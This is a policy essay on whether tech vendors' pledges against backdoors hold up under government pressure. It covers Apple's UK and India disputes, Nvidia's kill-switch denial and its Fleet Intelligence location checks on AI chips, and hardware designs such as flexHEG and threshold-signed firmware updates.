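Apple can say that it has kept its promise never to build a back door, since there is no public evidence that it has built one. AppleInsider's *Apple turns off data protection in the UK* takes roughly this view, saying that switching off the encryption "technically complies with the law" without creating a back door that Britain or criminals could use. Withdrawing the encryption was also honest, because British customers know that Apple can read their backups and can store files elsewhere if they mind. A secret back door would have left them believing that only they held the keys.

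Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, published by the cybersecurity news site The Record, wrote that Apple had apparently "effectively complied" by withdrawing the setting. The government wanted Apple to remain able to read iCloud accounts, and Apple can read the account of anyone in Britain who has tried to turn on the setting since February 2025. Officers with a warrant can get the same photos and notes from these accounts that a back door would have given them.

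Neither description is complete. Apple kept the setting available in the rest of the world, which would hardly have complied with a notice that applied worldwide, and it went to court twice. British customers who turned the setting on in time apparently still hold their own keys. The notice issued in September 2025 may require more than Apple has done, or it may only prevent Apple from bringing the setting back.

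For new British users, The Record's judgement is more useful because it is based on whether the state can now obtain something that the vendor had put out of its reach. A vendor can literally keep a pledge not to build a tool while its customers lose the protection they relied on. Apple limited the damage to one country, which mattered a great deal to its customers elsewhere. But when a vendor promises to refuse and then withdraws the feature, its refusal protects everyone except the people under the government that made the demand.

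### What the secrecy duty does to a pledge

Under the secrecy duty, nobody may tell customers whether a vendor has given in or refused, so the vendor's choice neither loses nor wins it customers. Customers can learn very little from a vendor's silence, since a company that has received no notice may also decline to comment. The duty also applies to employees, so an engineer who objects to the work risks a court order if she warns the public.

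The minister can also decide who may know about an order. Shortly before the tribunal's September 2026 hearing, US Senator Ron Wyden and Congressman Warren Davidson complained about this in a letter to the tribunal, which Carmichael and colleagues quote. Apple had told Congress that Britain would let the company brief the vice-president, the attorney general and their staff, but forbade it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Members of Congress, who were best placed to press for a public debate, could therefore learn less than the officials conducting private diplomacy.

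Apple partly got round its duty of secrecy by removing the Advanced Data Protection setting from British iPhones. It did so about two weeks after the *Washington Post*'s report, so customers could guess the reason. This worked because the setting is a switch that people can see. An extra entry on Apple's encrypted list of images would have given customers no such clue.

The rest of the story became public because someone told the *Washington Post*, British officials talked to newspapers, and American politicians complained openly. The tribunal's decisions were important too, but by November 2026 it was confirming what others had already disclosed, and it gave the leaks as a reason for doing so. A smaller vendor without political allies in Washington might receive a similar notice that never leaks. Martin also recalls the tribunal's earlier remark that the government can withdraw or settle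 a case if it would rather not confirm a notice. A court may therefore never rule on the secrecy of an unreported notice.

### India's undeletable app

On 28 November 2025 India's telecoms ministry gave phone makers 90 days to install a government app, Sanchar Saathi, on every new phone. Outlook Business' *Govt Orders Smartphone Makers to Preload Sanchar Saathi Cybersecurity App* lists Apple, Samsung, Vivo, Oppo and Xiaomi among the companies affected. According to Al Arabiya's *India orders pre-installation of government ‘cybersecurity’ app on all smartphones* (2025), they had to stop users from deleting the app and send it in a software update to phones already on their way to shops.

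The app helps people track and block stolen phones. According to government figures in Arab News' *India orders smartphone makers to preload state-owned cyber safety app* (2025), it has helped recover more than 700,000 lost phones, in a country with more than 1.2 billion mobile subscribers. The purpose was reasonable, and many people might have installed the app by choice, but critics objected to making it compulsory. An app that owners cannot remove gives the state a permanent place on their phones, and later updates could add functions unrelated to theft.

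The ministry had sent the order privately, but Reuters reported it on 1 December. LexisNexis' *Apple to resist India order to preload state-run Sanchar Saathi app*, a copy of a follow-up Reuters story, cited three sources who said Apple did not plan to comply and would tell the government why. Ellis-Petersen (2025) reported in the *Guardian* article *India revokes order to preload smartphones with state-owned security app* that Google had also made clear it would not comply. The government withdrew the order on 3 December, five days after the date on it. Jones (2025), in *Indian government uninstalls preloaded security app plan*, called this a rare reversal and noted the criticism from politicians, privacy advocates and technology companies.

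### Why refusal was easier in India

Reuters revealed India's order when companies still had almost all of their 90 days to object, so Apple could refuse before any deadline had passed. The British government was still declining to confirm its notice to Apple 21 months after the notice was first reported.

The Indian order also covered Apple's competitors. At least one other large American firm resisted it, and Indian politicians attacked it for their own reasons, so the government could not easily present the dispute as a foreign company defying the nation. The British notices, as far as anyone knows, concerned only Apple and an optional setting that many customers have never heard of.

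The Indian order was also politically riskier. Everyone who bought a phone in India would have found the app on it and been unable to remove it, and ministers would have had to defend that to voters. Many of those voters might never have heard of end-to-end encryption, but they would understand what an undeletable government app was.

All the opposition arrived in the same few days, so it is hard to say how much Apple's refusal contributed to the government's retreat, which might have happened anyway. The dispute also ended before India imposed any penalty, so it did not show how much Apple would sacrifice. Apple's refusal is good evidence that it will object when it has allies and time, but much weaker evidence of what it would do alone on the day of a deadline. As with the FBI's demand in 2016, Apple would have had to alter the iPhone's software for a government.

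India made a different kind of demand in 2026, asking Apple to remove an app from its Indian store. Jack Dorsey announced on 3 October that Apple had removed his offline messaging app, Bitchat, at the information technology ministry's request. The New Indian Express' *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (2026) reported that the ministry had relied on Section 69A of the Information Technology Act and alleged illegal content. Apple had removed the same app in China eight months earlier.

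Google also removed Bitchat in India, although it and Apple had both reportedly refused to install a government app ten months earlier. Sinha (2026), in *Apple, Google remove Bitchat in India on govt order*, argued that determined people would find other ways to install Bitchat, while ordinary users without the technical knowledge would lose access.

The ministry had a specific legal power this time, and Apple only had to remove an app from its store, as it had done with ICEBlock in the United States. Apple notified the developer that apps must obey the law wherever they are available, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes 'Bitchat' from 'India App Store' after MeitY order* (2026). Apple also disabled the test version in India, left Bitchat available in other countries, and advised the developer to contact the ministry with any questions.

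## Nvidia's statement that its chips have no kill switches, and the location checks that followed

Apple faced one government at a time in most of its disputes. In mid-2025 Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, came under conflicting pressure from the United States and China. American politicians wanted its chips to report their location, and Chinese officials suspected that the chips could already do so.

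The American pressure was a response to smuggling. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. But a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the US export rules, has very limited resources for finding smuggled chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms, such as periodic location checks, before export, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains. In July the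 White House also recommended exploring location verification.

On 31 July China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy American export limits. The American government had blocked H20 sales in April and agreed to allow them again only two weeks before the summons. The regulator cited the American calls for tracking and said American experts had described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies in Nvidia's chips. It told Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors and hand over documents, but published no test results.

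The bill gave Chinese buyers a reason to worry about future chips and Beijing a respectable basis for its accusation, although a proposal to require a function does not show that the function already exists.

### What Nvidia denied and what it allowed

Nvidia answered within a week in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company said its GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Nvidia described kill switches as built-in controls that can disable a GPU remotely without its user's knowledge and consent. It also denied that its chips contained spyware.

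Nvidia argued mainly that a hacker who learned to operate a kill switch could also turn off its GPUs, which run in hospital scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres. Owners cannot patch a flaw in silicon as they can faulty software. Nvidia cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence made people trust the technology less. Nvidia also compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

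Nvidia accepted some kinds of remote monitoring. It approved of software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and updates, provided that customers knew about it and consented. Some people had pointed to phone features that find or erase a lost handset as models for controls on chips. Nvidia replied that these were "optional software features, controlled by the user", and so were not hardware backdoors.

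Nvidia therefore ruled out hidden or hard-wired controls and accepted software that was visible and optional. It did not address software that was visible but compulsory, which it introduced 15 months later. It also did not discuss location checks, although both governments had just been talking about them.

In 2021, Nvidia released graphics cards with a compulsory limit that cut their speed by about half when they detected that someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia announced the limit because it wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. The limit was not a kill switch, but it shows that Nvidia can make a chip, its firmware and its drivers work together to restrict one kind of use.

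The August post also contained no pledge to refuse. Nvidia stated what its chips contained and argued against a law that would change them, but it did not say what it would do if Congress passed one. It came closest in the last sentence, where it wrote that kill switches and backdoors are not how trustworthy systems are built "and never will be". That is an opinion about good engineering, which Nvidia could still hold while obeying such a law.

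Buyers could not easily check Nvidia's denial. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and much of the firmware that runs it is secret. Nvidia praised independent validation in general terms but published no outside audit of the H20 with its denial. Buyers' best assurance was Nvidia's need to protect its reputation, since the discovery of a kill switch would badly damage its sales everywhere.

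### How China responded

The post did not satisfy the Chinese government. Within days, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, and officials reportedly urged Chinese companies to avoid it, particularly for government work. In September 2025 the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market.

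Reuters also gave some reason for suspicion on 13 August 2025, when it reported that US authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of servers they thought might be diverted to China. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that agents put the trackers in the packaging, and sometimes inside the servers, of Dell and Super Micro products containing Nvidia and AMD chips. This does not contradict Nvidia's denial, which covered only its own chips. But a Chinese company that bought a whole server could not learn from that denial whether something else in the box was reporting its location.

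Even so, Beijing's reaction is weak evidence that officials believed the H20 had a kill switch, because they had other reasons to discourage purchases. China wants its companies to buy chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, and a security warning helps achieve that whether or not it is true. China and the United States were also negotiating over trade, and Beijing could offer or withhold access for Nvidia.

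Beijing's later treatment of the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, also fits either motive. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in late November 2026, according to a Reuters report that Crawford (2026) discusses in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* Beijing had let some into the mainland but had not approved large-scale imports. A total ban would have been stronger evidence of fear, but fearful officials might still have let in a few chips for uses they considered safe.

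Chinese buyers kept acquiring Nvidia's chips. Crawford notes that several large internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000 H200s in recent months. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China, including its universities. These buyers may have needed the chips whether or not they trusted Nvidia's denial. A company that thinks there is a 5 percent chance of a remote shutdown may still prefer an H200 to a slower domestic chip. It can also keep the machine off the internet, which makes a remote command much less likely to reach it.

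### What Fleet Intelligence measures

In December 2025 Nvidia announced software, later named Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings from the chips to an online service that Nvidia runs, where the customer can see them on a dashboard.

Most of these readings, such as temperature, power use, memory errors, network traffic, driver versions and how busy each chip is, are unrelated to smuggling. An operator can use them to find an overheating rack or a part that is about to fail. The dashboard can also group machines by the location where the operator enrolled them.

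The tool also uses attestation, in which a chip produces signed evidence about itself. The agent requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs using certificates stored on the device. The agent then sends them to another Nvidia service, which compares them with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. When Nvidia made the tool generally available, it said these checks run daily or on demand. A pass shows that the evidence came from a genuine Nvidia chip with unaltered firmware, but it does not show where the chip is.

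Attestation in Fleet Intelligence works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two most recent chip generations. The tool can monitor the older Hopper generation but cannot check its signatures. The H20 and H200, the models at the centre of the dispute with China, are Hopper chips, so the tool gives much weaker evidence about them.

Nvidia (2026) publishes the agent's source code, so customers can see what it collects, and they can have it write the data to local files instead of sending it elsewhere. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can report on a chip but cannot change its settings. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* that if Nvidia found smuggled GPUs in China through the service, it could not use the service to switch them off.

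When a customer does send the data, Nvidia learns a good deal about how its chips are working. It also gathers anonymous information about faults across all the machines in the programme, which it wants to use to predict failures. According to Nvidia, the agent collects only data about the machine and its state, so the data should not reveal what model a customer is training. But a record of power use and activity could show how much computing a company does and when, which a competitor or an intelligence agency might want to know.

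### How reply time limits distance

A location label on a dashboard is poor evidence because an operator could enter a false one. In a delay-based check, which is harder to fool, a trusted computer at a known place (a landmark server) sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number stops anyone from preparing the answer in advance.

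Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets the reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction. Light moves through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Mainland China is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

The chip is probably much closer than 1,000 kilometres, because cables bend and computers take time to answer. A smuggler could use radio, which travels at nearly 300,000 kilometres per second, but this would raise the limit only to 1,500 kilometres. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer, because the reply cannot travel faster than light.

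A slow reply is much less informative. If the Singapore server had waited 40 milliseconds, the chip could have been up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes much of China. But a chip in neighbouring Malaysia could have taken just as long to reply if the network was busy. Investigators would need to repeat the test, or use several landmarks and see where their ranges overlap.

The method also works only if nothing but the real chip can sign with its secret key. If smugglers extracted that key, they could put it in a computer in Malaysia and run the chip in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a warning that adversaries with enough resources could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place.

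It is not entirely clear how far Fleet Intelligence relies on such timing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reported that the tool uses communication delays as well as readings from the servers. Nvidia described the attestation in some detail when it released the tool, but did not mention a timing check. Without one, the main evidence of a chip's location would be the operator's word.

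### How much such checks can achieve

The most thorough assessment of these location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in September 2026. It rates each method on its accuracy, its security, and whether regulators could verify its results and repeat it. Only delay-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, video inspections and inventory software fell short on security, so Fleet Intelligence would probably fall short too if it did not include a secure timing check.

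The researchers compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This result depends on the assumptions in their model and does not show that either method is worth its cost. CSET called the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial", and thought the technique's limitations had received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the checks would produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody could know how much smuggling they would deter.

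CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. At the speed of light in fibre, 20 miles corresponds to only a third of a millisecond in the round trip. That is good enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data centre from another in the same city. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* identifies another gap: chips are largely invisible to the method while they are in transit or in a warehouse, because they are not switched on. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

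A location check also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Singapore or Malaysia, and every chip there will correctly report a permitted location. Location checks therefore address smuggling but not remote use. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely together probably account for almost half of China's AI computing power.

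Smugglers are also unlikely to install Nvidia's agent on stolen chips, so Fleet Intelligence is more likely to expose them by showing that chips are missing. If a cloud company has bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 report from its data centres, an inspector can ask about the other 3,000. This works only if the company has to enrol all its chips, so a voluntary tool is of little use against smugglers.

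CSET recommended that an independent organisation certified by BIS should run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia runs Fleet Intelligence itself and would lose a customer if the tool exposed a large buyer as a smuggler. But an operator independent of Nvidia would not reassure a buyer who feared the US government, because that government would certify the operator.

### From an optional tool to a condition of supply

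Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, presenting it as a way to keep data centres running well. It called the service "opt-in" and repeated that its GPUs had no kill switches or backdoors. It also said they had no "hardware tracking technology", a denial it had not made in August. That denial covered only hardware, and the new software could indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this capability to Reuters at the time but would not say whether it could help prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

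In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives were apparently more confident in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman cosponsoring the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that they had responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this".

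Foster's account calls for some caution, because he supports the bill and said that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. The two statements also do not quite contradict each other. The association speaks for many chipmakers, some of which may lack Nvidia's technology, and the bill as drafted would accept inspections or company attestations in place of delay-based checks. But his account is plausible, since Nvidia already had a tool that could report a chip's country. If it is right, Nvidia let its trade association suggest that something might be impossible when its own staff thought it was easy. A vendor's claim that it cannot comply is therefore believable only if outsiders can check it.

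Political pressure rose sharply that month. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer under investigation for smuggling, had bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers, according to Grunewald.

Nvidia had begun to tighten its rules by then. On 6 November, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, in Tom's Hardware, relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Companies that did not want that status could apparently still decline to register.

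On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs for AI, outside the United States. Nvidia now described Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites and apply new American rules on remote access worldwide.

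The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Smugglers may have taken 450,000 chips into China in two years, more than four times as many. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover, or what would happen to a company that refused. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS would get any of the data outside an audit.

In a year, Nvidia went from offering the software to improve uptime to requiring it as a check on smuggling, before Congress passed any law that compelled it to. This looks like scope expansion, because Nvidia gave an existing tool a new purpose and made it compulsory for a large group of customers. Alternatively, Nvidia may have had the new purpose in mind from the start and talked about uptime because customers would like that better. In that case the purpose did not change, but the original announcement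 was less candid than it seemed.

Some customers will accept the requirement readily. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, worried that the new American rules were "vilifying an entire region". But he said his firm would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval for GPUs (Dylan Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Corporate customers restrained Google over Gmail, but large buyers of AI chips are less likely to restrain Nvidia while they need its chips more than it needs any one of them.

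### Huang's testimony

Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies like Nvidia could be trusted with sensitive technology without "perpetual oversight", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

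Huang (2026) told the committee in his written statement that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully" with whatever it decides. He added that America's national security comes first. He described Fleet Intelligence as technology Nvidia had developed to help detect and prevent smuggling, and he offered to share information with the government. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

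When Scott questioned him, Huang also conceded, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting Nvidia's chips. He may have learned more since then, but foreign buyers have also had to rely on Nvidia's word about what its chips contain, and they will have noticed that he changed his account when Congress was investigating him.

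Huang's promise to comply is weak evidence that Nvidia would accept new controls without opposing them. The head of an American company can hardly tell the Senate that he intends to break American law, and Nvidia had never said that it would. Apple also obeys American law, and it resisted the FBI in 2016 through a legal challenge. Huang did not rule out lobbying against a bill or contesting an order in court. But he was speaking to a committee that might help write the rules, and he did not argue against kill switches in his statement, although Nvidia had done so forcefully in August 2025.

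### What the August 2025 statement is still worth

Nvidia can fairly say that its original statement remains true. There is no public evidence that its chips contain a kill switch or a backdoor. Fleet Intelligence is publicly disclosed software that cannot turn a chip off. It is roughly the kind of tool Nvidia recommended in August 2025, when it favored transparent software over hard-wired controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, argues that location checks are not spyware, because spyware gets into a device without its user's consent. It adds that checking a chip's approximate region reveals much less than the power and temperature data that operators already collect.

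This defence is weakest on consent. Nvidia had distinguished acceptable software from backdoors partly by saying that acceptable software was optional and controlled by the user. A neocloud in Malaysia can still read the agent's source code, but if it declines to run the agent, it can no longer expect Nvidia to supply it as before. It may formally consent when it signs the contract, but that consent means little if no other company sells comparable chips. A buyer who read the August post could reasonably have concluded that neither Nvidia nor Washington would learn where its chips were unless it chose to tell them, but that will no longer be true for neoclouds outside the United States.

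Nvidia's statement still holds as a description of its chips, but it now gives foreign buyers less protection than it appeared to in 2025. For a company deciding whether to depend on Nvidia for the next five years, that loss matters more than whether the statement describes today's chips, because the company needs to know what Nvidia might add later. Huang's answer was, in effect, that this depends on the US government.

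The loss is still limited. Knowing that a chip is in Johor is very different from being able to switch it off, and the smuggling of chips is a good reason to want to know. Nvidia would also lose much more from a kill switch than from a location check. Hospitals, carmakers and governments that tolerate an audit of cloud companies might stop buying chips that someone in Washington could disable.

Some further steps would be easy, though. Nvidia could extend the requirement from neoclouds to universities or ordinary companies by changing its terms of sale. It could also give BIS continuous access to the location data instead of waiting for audits. That would change only what Nvidia did with the data after receiving it, so customers could not detect the change by reading the source code of the agent on their servers.

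Disabling chips that fail a location check would be harder, because the present software agent cannot do it. But in 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggested that regulators might one day lock or slow down chips in restricted places, once chips had the necessary mechanisms. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that he plans a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. Nvidia writes its chips' firmware and drivers, as it did for the cards that limited Ethereum mining, so it could add at least a crude version of such a control in an update. Nothing in its August 2025 post would prevent it from doing so if the law required it.

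## Engineering ways for a chipmaker to bind itself

Because Nvidia alone approves its chips' firmware, a government can demand that the company add a restriction to chips it sold years ago. Engineers can remove some of the vendor's power to make such changes by building chips that cannot run broader controls, or by giving others a veto over updates. They can also make it hard to hide any changes they can't prevent.

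### FlexHEG

FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) is a proposal for a tamper-resistant unit on AI chips. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, commissioned three reports on it, dated April 2025. The reports are mainly about helping rival states check each other's AI development, but a vendor could use the same design to give up sole control of a rule.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and everything else that can see the data and instructions passing in both directions. It can sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training a certain model took less than a given amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It can also block work that breaks a rule. The secure enclosure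 is a sealed casing around the AI chip and the guarantee processor. If someone breaks into it, sensors set off a response that erases the secret keys and can also ruin the AI chip by blowing large numbers of microscopic fuses. The designers would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

Updates can change the rules, so the risk of scope expansion depends on who can approve an update. Owners could set the rules for their own chips, or a government or group of states could set them for everyone. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch an arrangement in which a few major powers must all sign each update. An update would expire after, say, three months, and the chip would lock down unless its owner had installed the next one. The vendor could not widen a rule by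 itself, even if its home state ordered it to. But if the approving states agreed on a wider rule, they could impose it on every chip within months, and owners could not refuse it without their chips locking down.

In David Dalrymple's original concept, the rules would also have limited what later rules could contain, so that no update could make chips report to the authorities. This would have built a pledge to refuse into the hardware. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think it is probably infeasible in early versions. The chip would have to recognise a forbidden update, so someone would need to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" in a formal language. The firmware that enforced those definitions would have to be correct from the start, because nobody could change it later. They also doubted that people with the power to set rules would agree to limit that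 power.

The flexHEG reports acknowledge that governments could seriously abuse a worldwide system for controlling computation. One option, an operating licence that the chip must regularly renew, would amount to a remote off-switch. It would work better than a stop command, because an owner can block a command from reaching the chip but cannot forge a licence. To limit abuse, the reports propose requiring several states to consent to each rule and keeping flexHEG off personal devices. They also consider leaving out enforcement. A chip that only signs statements gives a government no new way to stop the chip from running. Its owner can decline to make a statement, although a government could still order the owner to make one.

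Beijing would be unlikely to trust a guarantee processor designed in California. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could review an existing design in detail or develop a new one together. Failing that, each unit could contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock down if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless without a matching backdoor in the other, but either bloc might be able to stop the chip by making its own processor disagree. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not have the blocs build each other's guarantee processors, because a deliberate flaw in a processor's licensing could let one bloc restrict the other's chips.

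### Functions that nobody can change

A vendor can also build a control without any means of changing it. For example, a circuit used for location checks could be built only to sign random numbers sent by a landmark server. No government order could turn that circuit into a lock on chips already sold, because it would have no connection to anything that stops the chip.

The rest of the chip would have to be just as limited, though. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small programmable processors, some of which run a component with access to everything on the chip. A vendor could put a lock in these processors' firmware without changing the signing circuit. It could make all the firmware permanent, but then it could not fix bugs or improve performance, and few customers would want the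 chip.

A fixed circuit also does not control how people use its answers. The list of permitted countries is kept outside the chip. If Washington removed Malaysia from the list, a chip there would sign its answers as before, but its owner might lose access to new supplies. Nvidia likewise made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers by changing its terms of supply, not its chips.

One-time fuses, which are chip elements that can be switched once and never switched back, give the vendor more choice about when to bind itself. A vendor could burn a fuse to disable a feature, or burn in the public keys that the chip uses to check updates. It could not then reverse that choice on that chip, even under a court order, unless it had left a way to do so in the firmware.

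The same technique can also work against the owner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes adding a licence requirement to AI chips through firmware. To stop owners from reinstalling older firmware without the requirement, the chip would keep a minimum version number that can only rise, a common defence that manufacturers often build from fuses. The paper adds that one further firmware update could introduce more detailed controls on use. That update would expand the scope of the controls, and the rising version number would prevent owners from undoing it.

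Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet under which a chip's rules could only become more permissive. This would stop anyone from expanding the controls on existing chips, but nobody could add a restriction if AI turned out to be more dangerous than expected. If owners were free to decline updates, the ratchet would need no special hardware, because they would install only updates that left them better off.

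### Owner consent and expiry dates

A chip could require both the vendor and the chip's owner to sign any update. A government could then no longer change the chip by secretly compelling the vendor alone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that chips without forced updates, used only to verify claims, would come closest to the privacy that Dalrymple originally wanted.

Requiring the owner's consent to updates is less useful if the vendor puts a security fix and a new restriction in the same update. The owner then has to choose between leaving the chip vulnerable and accepting the restriction. The vendor can also make future sales or technical support depend on accepting the update. An owner who can't read the firmware may agree to an update without understanding what it does.

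Governments have a different objection, that smugglers will not consent to a rule against smuggling. Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient if a chip only has to prove how its owner used it, because the proof shows which version of the rules the chip was running, and anyone who wants proof under newer rules can reject proof from an older version. But if the aim is to prevent a forbidden use, owners could avoid the new rules by not installing the update.

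The effect of an expiry date depends on what stops when the date passes. If the control switches off, a government must keep obtaining approval to retain it, so a rule adopted in an emergency lapses unless someone renews it. Under the flexHEG arrangement, the chip itself switches off, which gives anyone who can withhold the next update power over every owner. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips might refuse to sign updates for everyone else's.

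They would therefore let some fraction of the approving states extend the current version. Requiring too few signatures would let a state publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres, but if too many were required, a small group could again threaten to block extensions to get its way.

### Five key holders

Under threshold signing, an update is valid only if at least k of n independent key holders approve it. Suppose a vendor shares the power to approve updates with four outside organisations. The chip stores all five public keys. When an update arrives, the chip computes the update's fingerprint, checks the attached signatures and counts how many different key holders have signed. It installs the update only if the count reaches k.

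Now suppose a state can compel two of the five. The table shows what it could do under different thresholds.

| Signatures required | Holders needed to push an update through | Holders needed to block one | What a state with two holders can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 | Impose any rule |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | Neither impose nor block |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 | Block every update |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 | Block every update |

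A state that controls two of the five holders needs one more signature to impose a rule under 3-of-5 and two more under 4-of-5. If its two holders refuse to sign, the other three can still approve an update under 3-of-5, but not under 4-of-5. The stricter threshold would therefore let the state block security fixes as well as new rules. If researchers found a serious flaw in the chip, the state could prevent the repair while its intelligence agency exploited the flaw.

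If k of n holders must approve an update, blocking one takes n − k + 1 holders. (Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as n − k, which is one too few.) The numbers needed to approve and to block always add up to n + 1, so with five holders, any extra protection against a bad update makes it easier to block a good one. Adding holders helps. If five of seven must approve, a state with two holders can neither push an update through nor block one, and it would need three more to impose a rule.

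If a new rule required four signatures but a security fix only three, three holders could add a new rule through a security fix, because both can be written as code in the same update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a lower threshold only for narrow changes, such as adjusting a number within a range that the holders have already approved. The list of holders needs at least as much protection as the rules, because an update could change it. Otherwise, a state that controlled three holders even briefly could use them to remove the other two.

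The key holders also need to be in different jurisdictions. Suppose each of the five has a 20 percent chance of giving in to pressure, independently of the others. The chance that at least three give in is about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent if the vendor alone held the key. But if all five are in one country, a single law could compel them together. They would then all give in or all hold out, and the chance would be 20 percent again.

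Under a 3-of-5 scheme, no state should be able to compel more than two holders, so the vendor needs holders in at least three states. Apple's rule that organisations in two jurisdictions had to submit an image followed the same principle. Five holders in five states would be safer, although allied governments might still act together. A foreign address is also not enough by itself, because the US and Swiss governments can both pressure a Swiss foundation whose engineers live in California.

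Unlike reputation, threshold signing does not depend on publicity. A key holder under a secrecy order may be unable to tell anyone about a demand, but if it withholds its signature, the chip will have one fewer signature toward the threshold.

### Open firmware and public logs

Key holders also need to know what they are signing. A vendor can publish its firmware's source code, which programmers write and read, but the chip runs a file compiled from it. A dishonest vendor could publish harmless source code and sign a file compiled from something else. Reproducible builds make this detectable, because anyone who compiles the published code with the specified tools gets the same file, bit for bit, and can compare it with the one the vendor signed.

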